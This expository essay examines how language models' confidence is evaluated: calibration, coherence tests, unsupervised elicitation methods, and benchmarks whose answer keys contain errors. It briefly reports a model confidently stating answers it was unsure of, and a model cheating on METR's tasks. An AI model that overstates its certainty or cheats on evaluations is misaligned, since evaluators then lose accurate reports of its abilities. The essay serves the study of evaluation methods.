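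One way of doing this requires only a record of past forecasts and weather. Suppose the forecaster uses the figures 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and records how often it has rained after each. Rain can't have been too rare after forecasts of 0% or too frequent after forecasts of 100%, so there are two neighbouring figures, say 50% and 60%, where it has rained at least 50% of the time after the lower forecast and at most 60% of the time after the higher one. She picks one of the two at random. If it rains, picking 60% improves her record at 60%, while picking 50% worsens her record at 50%. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With the right odds, the improvements and losses nearly cancel on average whether or not it rains, so her errors grow much more slowly than the number of forecasts, apart from a small remainder due to the 10-point steps, which finer steps would reduce.

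The method requires no barometer or knowledge of weather, so it would work equally well for football results or bank failures. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* notes that such algorithms guarantee calibration even when they forecast an opponent's behaviour. A good calibration record therefore doesn't by itself show that a forecaster knows anything about the subject.

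The method requires the outcome to be revealed after every forecast, so a forecaster cannot use it to achieve even this empty sort of calibration on questions that nobody can check. A 1985 theorem of Dawid's about when forecasters must come to agree has the same requirement.

### Measurements on language models

Researchers have measured how well language models' confidence matches their success, but by different standards of success. The most direct recent test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a confidence with each answer. An answer counted as correct if it matched a key that the researchers had confirmed by calculation or against primary sources. A quarter of the questions were "unknowable" ones that the researchers could check but the models could not, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular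 street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but 200 questions are too few to tell these scores apart. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, and five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random with 25% confidence.

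ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, which needs some care. A model that was right half the time and always said 50% would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.25, worse than the random guesser. A calibrated model cannot score above 0.25, however, because *y*(1 − *y*) never exceeds that. Flash-Lite is therefore certainly miscalibrated, while for a model that scores between 0.1875 and 0.25 the Brier score alone can't settle the question. On the unknowable questions, the strong models tended to say 25% and were right considerably more often than that. Perhaps the wrong options were easier to rule out than the researchers intended, although the human volunteer got only 28% of them right.

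Models did worse on forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, about events after the models' training data ended. An answer was correct if it matched what happened. All five models were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.120, while GPT-5.2 in its "XHigh" reasoning setting had an ECE of 0.395 despite comparable accuracy. Only one model had a better Brier score than a forecaster would get by stating the overall frequency of success every time, as Ann does.

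These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The effect of extra reasoning is less clear. Within the GPT-5 family, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found better Brier scores at the standard and high reasoning settings (0.117 and 0.121) than at the low setting (0.141), whereas Nel found worse calibration in models with enhanced reasoning. Both could be right if extra reasoning improves calculations but only raises a model's confidence in its guesses about next month's events.

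Discrimination varies with the questions too. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small open models judge whether their own answers were true, and used the probability of "True" as a measure of confidence. An answer counted as correct if it matched the benchmark's answer key. Phalod calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 50% is chance. Qwen-7B scored 88.6% on ARC-Challenge, which has difficult questions that need reasoning and knowledge, but only 66.7% on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. TinyLlama scored 36.3% on TruthfulQA with the standard prompt, so its incorrect answers usually received higher confidence than its correct ones.

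Post-training, the further training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant, can make the model's confidence more or less reliable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human preferences, the method used for InstructGPT, distorted a model's internal probabilities. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports the opposite effect from training aimed directly at confidence. After the model had finished reasoning, the training rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors. Most of the model's remaining errors then came with low confidence, and a strict measure of confident error fell more than tenfold, with no loss of reasoning accuracy. Such rewards require answers that a person or program has already marked right or wrong.

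Part of the problem may be how models turn an internal estimate into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction in models' activations carries well-calibrated information about whether an answer is accurate, while stated confidence varies along another direction, nearly at a right angle to the first (cosine similarity below 0.04). When the researchers steered the stated confidence towards the internal estimate, calibration error fell substantially.

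Anthropic describes a related fault in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's testing. The company found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This is a finding about honesty, so all of those answers could have been right.

### What calibration takes for granted

Van Fraassen's formal definition of calibration begins with the proportion of true propositions in a set, even though he wrote that calibration plays the role for probability forecasts that truth plays in other contexts. The state of the world determines which propositions are true. The formulas for ECE and the Brier score likewise require someone to mark each answer correct or incorrect first. If the answer key is faulty, a system can score as perfectly calibrated even when its confidence doesn't match how often it is actually right.

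Calibration presupposes a notion of correctness and cannot supply one, so an evaluator should not accept as correct whichever answers make the system calibrated. Suppose a system states with 70% confidence, for each of 100 species of crustacean, that the species feels pain. One biologist counts a species as feeling pain if it tends its wounds, and 70 species qualify. Another requires a certain brain structure, and 20 qualify. The system is perfectly calibrated by the wound standard and far too confident by the brain standard, but this is no reason to prefer the wound standard. There are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to mark exactly 70 of the 100 answers correct, and the system is perfectly calibrated under all of them, even if the 70 are picked at random.

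## How far can internal consistency stand in for the truth?

An evaluator without an answer key can still compare a system's answers with one another. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that a sealed jar holds more than 300 coins and, in another conversation, a 60% chance that it holds 300 or fewer. Exactly one of these claims is true, so the two figures should add up to 100%. They add up to 130%, so the evaluator can tell that they are incoherent without opening the jar.

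Several tests of coherence need no labels. If exactly one of several answers must be right, their probabilities should sum to 1. A claim should never be more probable than something it entails, so "the jar holds 312 coins" can't be likelier than "the jar holds more than 300 coins". Two wordings of the same question should get the same answer.

A failed consistency test can show that the system's figures need changing even when nobody knows the truth. Someone who bets at the system's odds would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the jar holds more than 300 coins, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.30 and together return exactly $1, whatever the jar holds. Lowering both figures by 15 points, to 55% and 45%, also improves the Brier score in either case. The sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.45 to 0.405 if the jar holds more than 300 coins, and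 from 0.65 to 0.605 if it doesn't.

With yes-or-no answers, contradictions set an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a system judges 1,000 claims and their negations, and affirms both in 120 cases. At least 120 of its 2,000 answers are false, so its accuracy is at most 94%. But consistency doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because a system that rejected every true claim and affirmed its negation would never contradict itself and would get every answer wrong.

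### Coherence tests on language models

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, applied such tests to three measures of a model's confidence. Their main experiments used one open reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. The first measure was the model's stated confidence, which they got by asking for the probability that the answer it had just given was correct. For the second, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and calculated P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) from the probabilities it assigned to the two words.

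The third measure was sampled agreement, which Matta and colleagues call SliCK after earlier work. The model answers the same question 16 times with some randomness, then groups its answers by meaning. The confidence in an answer is the share of samples that agree with it. If 12 of the 16 answers are "Brasília", the confidence in Brasília is 75%. A related measure, semantic entropy, also groups answers by meaning but describes how spread out they are. It equals −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. It is 0.69 if the answers split evenly between two meanings and 0 if all 16 mean the same, even if they all repeat the same misconception.

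On 1,500 short factual questions, the sums for the first two measures were far from 1, missing by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for the true-or-false measure. This happens when, for example, the samples contain six different answers and the model is almost certain of each one when asked about it. Sampled agreement sums to 1 by construction, because it is each answer's share of the 16 samples.

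For the entailment test, Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where Pelé was born?" They compared the model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence when it was given the answer to the first step and only had to name the capital of Brazil. The second task is easier, so the model should be at least as confident on it. When confidence was measured by sampled agreement, the model was less confident on the easier task for 31.0% of the questions.

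The other measures had violation rates as low as 4.9% because their scores were saturated, meaning that nearly all of them were at the extremes, mostly close to 100%. Like the constant forecaster in the previous section, a model that reports 100% for everything never gives a harder question higher confidence than an easier one, and its confidence never changes with the wording. The saturated measures were also far worse calibrated than sampled agreement. They gave correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones only 56% and 60% of the time, compared with 82.5% for sampled agreement.

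However, the 31% figure reflects the model's beliefs only if the share of samples that give an answer equals the model's degree of belief in it. Matta and colleagues state this assumption and note that a violation may mean that the beliefs are incoherent or that the assumption is false. They argue that either fault makes the figures unfit for decisions that need coherent probabilities.

The assumption is doubtful because the spread of the samples depends on a setting called temperature, which was 0.5 in these experiments. For one-word answers, this setting squares the model's original probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the model originally gives 40% to one answer and 10% to each of six others for the whole question, and 50% to each of two answers for the easier question. These probabilities pass the test because 40% is less than 50%. After squaring and rescaling, the leading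 answer to the whole question has 73%, while each answer to the easier question still has 50%, so the probabilities fail the test.

Chance can also produce violations. If a model has an 80% chance of giving its most common answer to each question, 16 samples of each will show more agreement on the harder question about 41% of the time. Small violations are therefore weak evidence of real inconsistency, although Matta and colleagues report that many were substantial.

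The entailment itself is less strict than it looks. Suppose a model is convinced that an obscure engineer born in Burundi was born in France. It might answer "Paris" with 95% confidence when asked for the capital of his country of birth, but hesitate between Gitega and Bujumbura when asked for the capital of Burundi. The test would count this as a violation, even though the model's beliefs are coherent and its mistake is about where the engineer was born. For these reasons, 31% probably overstates how often the model's beliefs conflict.

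Matta and colleagues ran smaller versions of the tests on nine other models. The five with entailment results had violation rates from 14% to 40%, but the standard errors imply that each rate is based on only 14 to 40 questions. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Within the Llama 3 family, the spread of sampled agreement across paraphrases rose from 0.25 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.63 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

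One way to separate incoherence from ignorance is to ask multiple-choice questions where every option is correct. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test whether a model's beliefs stayed consistent as its context grew longer. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but model size alone did not. The models with that training also made more logical errors, so keeping to a belief and reasoning well from it seem to be partly separate abilities.

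### Checking one model against another

Coherence tests can also compare two models. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two models forecast whether an investment will double in value. The primary model forecasts a 10% chance in half the cases and a 70% chance in the other half. The reference model, which people trust to be calibrated, always forecasts 50%.

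If the primary model is calibrated, the investment doubles in 10% of cases in one half and 70% in the other, or 40% overall. If the reference is calibrated, it doubles in 50% overall. The two models therefore can't both be calibrated, whatever the outcomes. Kong and colleagues call two models mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated, so these two are not. A trader could exploit the conflict by buying tickets that pay $1 if the investment doubles at the primary model's prices, which average 40 cents, and selling them at the reference's price of 50 cents.

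Since people trust the reference, they should change the primary model. Any pair of figures that averages 50% is compatible with the reference, including 0% and 100%, or 50% and 50%. The method chooses the pair closest to the original figures, which is called projection. With squared distance, the closest pair to 10% and 70% is 20% and 80%, because raising both by 10 points brings the average to 50% with the smallest sum of squared changes.

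This lowers the average Brier loss, (*p* − *y*)², by exactly 0.01. Raising a forecast *p* by 0.1 changes its loss by

(*p* + 0.1 − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)² = 0.2(*p* − *y*) + 0.01.

The forecasts average 0.4. If half of the investments double, the outcomes average 0.5 and the mean change is 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.5) + 0.01 = −0.01, regardless of which ones double.

| Share that double where the model said 10% | Share that double where it said 70% | Overall share | Loss at 10% and 70% | Loss at 20% and 80% |
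|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 70% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.16 |

In the third row, the primary model has the answer backwards, and the adjustment improves its figures only slightly, so they are still very poor. In the last row, the primary model is right and the reference is wrong, so the adjustment increases the loss by 0.01. The adjustment breaks even at an overall share of 45%.

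The method therefore depends on trusting the reference. "Always 50%" doesn't help distinguish good investments from bad ones, but if it is calibrated, it still provides the information that half of them double, which somebody must have had grounds for believing. Kong and colleagues also cover references that are only roughly calibrated. The guaranteed improvement then shrinks as the reference's calibration error grows, and it can vanish.

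They prove that the method can guarantee an improvement only when the two models are not mutually calibrated. If the reference always predicted 40%, the two would be mutually calibrated and the method would change nothing. Yet the investment might double in 80% of the cases where the primary model predicted 10% and in none where it predicted 70%. The overall share would still be 40%, so the reference would be calibrated even though the primary model was useless.

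Kong and colleagues tested the method on three families of open models with about 8 billion parameters. In each family, the primary model was a post-trained model and the reference was its base model, which was usually less accurate but better calibrated. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the method reduced the expected calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.127 to 0.035 and that of Ministral-3-8B from 0.166 to 0.022, with almost no change in accuracy.

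The result was weaker for LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose calibration error fell from 0.253 to 0.134. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that uses labelled answers, reached 0.036. Replacing the reference with a dummy that gave every option the same probability produced much smaller improvements, so the base models were contributing real information. A base model could help without being very well calibrated. Ministral's had an error of 0.135 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and still helped reduce the primary model's error from 0.169 to 0.057.

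The adjustment used no labels, but Kong and colleagues needed the benchmarks' answer keys to calculate these errors and confirm that the base models were better calibrated. They recommend the method only when prior knowledge or a small labelled sample supports the choice of reference. When nobody can check the answers, this support has to come from other questions.

### Finding the truth without labels

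Some researchers have used consistency to work out which answers a model treats as true. They call this unsupervised elicitation because, unlike the probes described earlier, it tries to draw out what the model knows without labelled examples. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the idea that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a model are likely to share.

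The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It then adjusts the activations so that the words "Yes" and "No" don't account for the main difference between them. A probe assigns the first text a probability *p*₊ of being true and the second a probability *p*₋. Training minimises

[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

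The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that achieves this by assigning 0.5 to every statement. A probe that returns 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that returns 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could return 1 and 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and 0 and 1 for the rest. Its loss would be zero, the best possible, even though its answers would depend on letter counts rather than truth.

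The proof shows that such probes are possible in principle, but training might still tend to find probes that track truth. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by asking Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The method classified the reviews well without these words, but its accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when they were added. Many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the film, and the probes predicted that opinion.

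Even if a probe has found the right property, consistency doesn't show which side of it means "true", because swapping the labels leaves the answers just as consistent. Researchers chose the side that gave more than 50% accuracy, but they needed an answer key to measure this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distractions, such as the word "Banana", by grouping similar activations and adjusting each group separately. This helps only if the groups reflect the distraction and not truth itself.

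A later method gave much better results. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation, or ICM, which searches for a whole set of labels that fit together. It gives each possible set a score,

*U* = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. To calculate mutual predictability, the method hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. A set scores well if a model could infer each label from the rest. The contradictions are simple ones, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct.

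The search usually starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the label anyway, but less often as the search goes on. Accepting some lower scores helps the search avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels.

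| Task | ICM | Training on human or benchmark labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

These results are impressive, and Wen and colleagues say they were very sceptical of them at first. They repeated the work with a copy of the data without labels, and one of them replicated it independently with different code and another model. The middle row is especially encouraging, because popular misconceptions are also consistent with one another and the method could easily have found those instead.

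Every percentage in the table still depends on reference labels. The maths score used published solutions, with a second language model checking the intermediate steps, and the misconceptions score used the benchmark's answer key. For helpfulness, the key was the majority vote of four people, so 68.0% measures agreement with human judgement. Without a key, the method would still produce labels, but nobody could calculate their accuracy.

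Logical consistency also contributed less than the method's name suggests. Removing it made results only moderately worse on misconceptions, but it was essential on helpfulness, where the search without it almost always gave every pair of replies the same label. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the method's success to mutual predictability, which depends on concepts the model already has. They tested this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to connect quality with the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM is also limited to tasks with few possible answers, because conditioning each label on all the others takes a lot of computation. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes a related measure that conditions each answer only on earlier ones and can handle open-ended text.

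If a model's most prominent concept is something other than truth, the search may find that concept instead. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested contrast-consistent search and several other methods under harder conditions. They replaced ICM with a less compute-intensive procedure that repeatedly gives the model its own labels as examples, which earlier work had found about equally accurate. When they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning.

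They also mixed maths problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and intermediate scores to the political claims, but these methods gave about equally confident scores to both. In practice such errors could go unnoticed, because people would use the methods where they had no labels to check the scores against.

### A coherent set of false answers

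The jar from the first section shows how completely coherence and truth can come apart. Suppose it holds 305 five-gram coins and the 35-gram pebble, so that its weight points to 312 coins. A system that knows the weights but not about the pebble might give these answers:

| Question | System's answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| How many coins are in the jar? | 312 | 305 |
| Is the number even? | Yes | No |
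| Could 13 people share the coins equally? | Yes, 24 each | No |
| What do the coins weigh altogether? | 1,560 grams | 1,525 grams |
| Is there anything else in the jar? | No | Yes |

All five answers are wrong, but they fit together and agree with the scales. The system could repeat them in any wording and in all 16 samples. Its probabilities could obey the axioms of probability, with 97% for "312 coins" and 98% for "an even number". The answers would also score well on mutual predictability, since anyone who knew the weights and four of the answers could work out the fifth.

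Many other sets of answers are also coherent, because each possible number of coins has its own. Coherence rules out even less when the questions are logically unrelated. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to answer 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions without contradiction, and only one of them is entirely correct.

Training a system to be consistent doesn't remove this difficulty. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for such training in *Position* because many faults, such as changing an answer to please the user, appear only when someone compares several responses. They concede that a model might satisfy the training in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training. They also acknowledge that training for calibration requires an outside source of truth. A system that said 305 in one conversation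 and 312 in another could become consistent by saying 312 in both. After such training, a lack of contradictions would also be weaker evidence that the system knew the answer.

Coherence is more useful when new evidence arrives. Suppose an X-ray shows a pebble in the jar, and a geologist estimates from its size that it weighs 35 grams. To stay coherent, a system that accepted this estimate would have to change all five answers, because only 305 coins would then match the reading on the scales.

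## What if the answer key is itself wrong?

The corrected count of 305 coins depends on the geologist's estimate of the pebble's weight. If the pebble weighs 30 grams instead of 35, the jar holds 306 coins, and an evaluator who uses 305 as the answer will mark the correct count wrong. Most accuracy figures for learned systems likewise depend on an answer key that may contain errors.

### Reference standards in medicine and measurement

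In medicine, a reference standard is the best available method for finding out whether a patient has a condition. It used to be called a "gold standard", which wrongly suggests that the method never fails. To evaluate a new test, researchers run it and the reference standard on the same patients and count how often the two agree. For years laboratories diagnosed chlamydia, a bacterial infection, by growing the bacteria from a swab. Some bacteria die on the way to the laboratory, so this method misses some infections. When tests for the bacteria's DNA arrived, some of their apparent false positives came from patients who really were infected.

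Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate terms for the truth and the standard. In the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a true value is one that fits the definition of the quantity, while a reference value is one that people use as a basis for comparison. A reference value normally comes with a stated uncertainty. Suppose a technician uses a steel weight to check the scales that weighed the jar, and the weight's certificate gives 2,000.0 grams with an uncertainty of 0.1 grams. If the scales show 2,003 grams, they are almost certainly wrong, but if they show 2,000.05, the technician can't tell whether the error lies in the scales or in the weight. The laboratory that issued the certificate had compared the weight with a better one, and each such comparison adds to the uncertainty. Answer keys in machine learning rarely come with a stated uncertainty.

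Until 2019 the chain of comparisons ended at a metal cylinder near Paris, whose mass defined the kilogram. Over a century, the masses of its official copies drifted from its own by roughly 50 micrograms, but the cylinder still had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition. People can define a unit this way, but writing an answer key for X-rays doesn't determine which patients have pneumonia.

The history of thermometers, which the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows how people can justify a scale when they have no better one to check it against. Evenly spaced marks on a mercury thermometer are accurate only if mercury expands equally for equal rises in temperature. Testing this requires measuring the mercury's volume at several known temperatures, which requires a thermometer already known to be right. In the 1840s the French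 physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested instead whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed close together, so he preferred air thermometers.

Regnault's test checks only consistency, so a whole family of thermometers could agree and still be wrong. Chang argues that thermometry progressed anyway because people started with a standard they knew to be imperfect, used it to build a better one, and then used the better one to correct the original. People trusted early thermometers partly because the readings broadly matched what felt warm or cold. Those thermometers then showed that the temperature of a cellar hardly changes, even though it feels warm in winter and cool in summer. Kelvin later defined temperature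 without reference to any particular substance, so physicists could work out how far off air thermometers were. On this account, it is reasonable to use a faulty answer key as long as something can still overturn it.

### What a faulty key does to a score

For yes-or-no questions, a short calculation shows how errors in the key affect a system's measured accuracy. Let *a* be the share of questions the system gets right and *r* the share the key gets right. Assume that their errors are independent, so that learning that the key is wrong on a question gives no information about whether the system is. Assume also that the errors are symmetric, meaning equally common whether the true answer is yes or no. The system matches the key when both are right, which happens on a share *ar* of the questions. It also matches when both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be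 the same. The measured accuracy *g* is therefore

*g* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

With a key that is 90% right, a system that is 95% right scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

| System | Answers that are right | Answers that match the key |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 100% | 90% |
| Good system | 95% | 86% |
| Copy of the key | 90% | 100% |

The copy repeats every error in the key, so the formula for independent errors doesn't apply to it. It gets the best score even though it is the worst of the three systems.

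The key distorts calibration too. If the good system states 95% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but an evaluator who uses this key will find it 9 points overconfident. If its developers then train it to state 86%, its measured calibration error falls to zero and its real calibration error rises from zero to 9 points.

An evaluator who knows *r* can solve the formula for *a*:

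*a* = (*g* + *r* − 1) / (2*r* − 1).

Here (0.86 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.95, which recovers the true accuracy. The evaluator has to estimate *r* separately, perhaps by carefully rechecking a sample of labels or by comparing several fallible judges. If *r* is 0.88 instead of 0.90, the same score implies an accuracy of 97.4%. The formula also becomes useless as *r* approaches 0.5. At *r* = 0.55, an error of one percentage point in *g* becomes an error of ten in *a*, and at *r* = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because a key no better than a coin toss carries no information.

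A failure of independence is more serious, because it can be large without anyone noticing. Let *c* be the share of questions on which the system and the key are both wrong. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so, with no assumption about independence,

*g* = *a* + *r* − 1 + 2*c*.

If a system scores 86% against a key that is 90% right, its true accuracy is *a* = 0.96 − 2*c*, where *c* is the share of questions on which it makes the same error as the key. Its accuracy is therefore 96% if it shares none of the key's errors and 76% if it shares all of them (*c* = 0.10). We can't tell from the score alone where in this range the system falls. Shared errors are likely when a system has learned from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the key, or from the key itself.

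Asymmetric errors have a similar effect. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease and the key misses half of them, so it is again 90% right. A system that is 95% right scores 85% against this key if all its errors are false alarms, and 90% if they are all missed cases that occur independently of the key's.

With open-ended questions, two wrong answers are usually different, so the score is close to *ar*, or 85.5% in the original example.

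Statistical guarantees have the same limitation. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a method that has a language model reply "I don't know" when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the answers it does give are correct. But they define "correct" relative to a ground-truth answer, so the bound is on agreement with the answer key.

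### How wrong real answer keys are

The share of faulty problems in a real benchmark can be far larger than the 10% in this example. FrontierMath is a collection of original and very difficult problems, each meant to have a definite answer, that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with expert mathematicians. According to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*, another mathematician reviewed each problem, and an early second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the following month the organisation corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the collection.

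Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part. If all 19 faults made right answers score zero, a perfect system would have scored 62%. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, scored 38% on the uncorrected Tier 4. On the same assumption, the model earned about three fifths of the marks it could have earned.

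Some errors were in the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem whose statement contained an error. Several models had correctly answered the problem as printed, which differed from the one its author intended.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the easier tiers and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. A model trained on those solutions might copy the key, errors included. Epoch can look for this by comparing results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with results on the rest. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. In Tier 4 it solved 25% and 55%, respectively, the opposite of what copying would produce. Neither difference is statistically significant, so there is no good evidence of copying here, though a modest amount could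 easily go undetected in samples this small.

Tests of computer code can reject correct code or accept incorrect code. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real software faults to repair and counts a repair as correct if it passes a set of tests. The Decoder reports, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that reject correct repairs, which is at least 16% of the full set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

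An audit that starts from the problems models fail will mostly find tests that are too strict, and it will miss incorrect answers that the tests accept. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tool called UTBoost, which added further tests and exposed incorrect repairs that SWE-bench had accepted.

Errors in a key don't always change which system scores highest. Under the formula, independent errors shrink the gaps between systems but preserve their order, if the key is more than 50% right and the test is large enough. After the FrontierMath correction, all scores rose and the ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a vendor's blog post. By contrast, *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* cites an audit of tests in which models turn ordinary questions into database queries. There, correcting the key could change the ranking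 of methods. Unless that was due to chance, the errors had favoured some methods over others.

Sometimes the dispute is about what should count as success. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure, and 53% if the evaluator discards those 15 tasks. The evaluator can't choose between these figures by checking the outputs more carefully, and has to decide what the test is meant to measure.

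Other benchmarks don't compare answers with the truth. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined how nine benchmarks assign scores. Some graded only the form of an answer, such as whether it filled in the required fields. Others had a language model decide whether the answer passed, and in the case the paper audited, there was no reference answer to compare it with. A well-formed fabrication can pass either test.

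An answer key can also have few errors. The *ATBench* benchmark contains 1,000 records of AI systems' actions, each labeled safe or unsafe. Five researchers checked all the records, with two people on each, and *ATBench* (2026) reports that they changed only 5 of these labels. They changed 165 of the more detailed labels on the unsafe records, which give the source of the risk, how the system failed and the resulting harm. A key can therefore be reliable for one question and much less reliable for a more detailed question about the same material. The reviewers came from the team that built the benchmark, so they may have shared some of its assumptions.

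Audits need checking as well. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a faulty audit procedure that had loaded one benchmark with the correct option listed first. The paper's corrected procedure identified refusals in another benchmark by matching ten text patterns, and nobody had compared the results with human labels. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) flags a label in a test of medical calculations only if at least four of five runs of an automated auditor find it wrong. Requiring agreement filters out the auditor's occasional errors, but if the auditor has learned a medical formula incorrectly, all five runs may make the same mistake.

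### Revising the key during the test

When a system disagrees with the answer key, the system may be right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a procedure for this situation, called audit-then-score. The key begins as a set of labels from human experts, each with a written rationale. When a system disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence. An auditor, either a person or another program, compares the two cases and changes the label if the system's evidence is better. The system is then scored against the revised key.

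The researchers tested it on research reports written by AI systems, where checking a single claim can take hours. The experts were PhD students who had published in the relevant fields and proposed the research questions themselves. They judged whether the scientific literature supported sampled claims. About a quarter of the claims were hidden checks with known answers. The researchers made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence. The rest were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source.

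Working alone, the experts were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims. They then audited challenges from three successively stronger AI systems, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The 60.8% therefore mostly reflects how often experts missed a planted error, and their accuracy on ordinary claims could be quite different. Some of the later improvement may also have come from experts becoming more willing to reject claims, or from their looking at the same claims again. Still, a 30-point increase is large, and comparing two written cases is plausibly easier than searching the literature from scratch.

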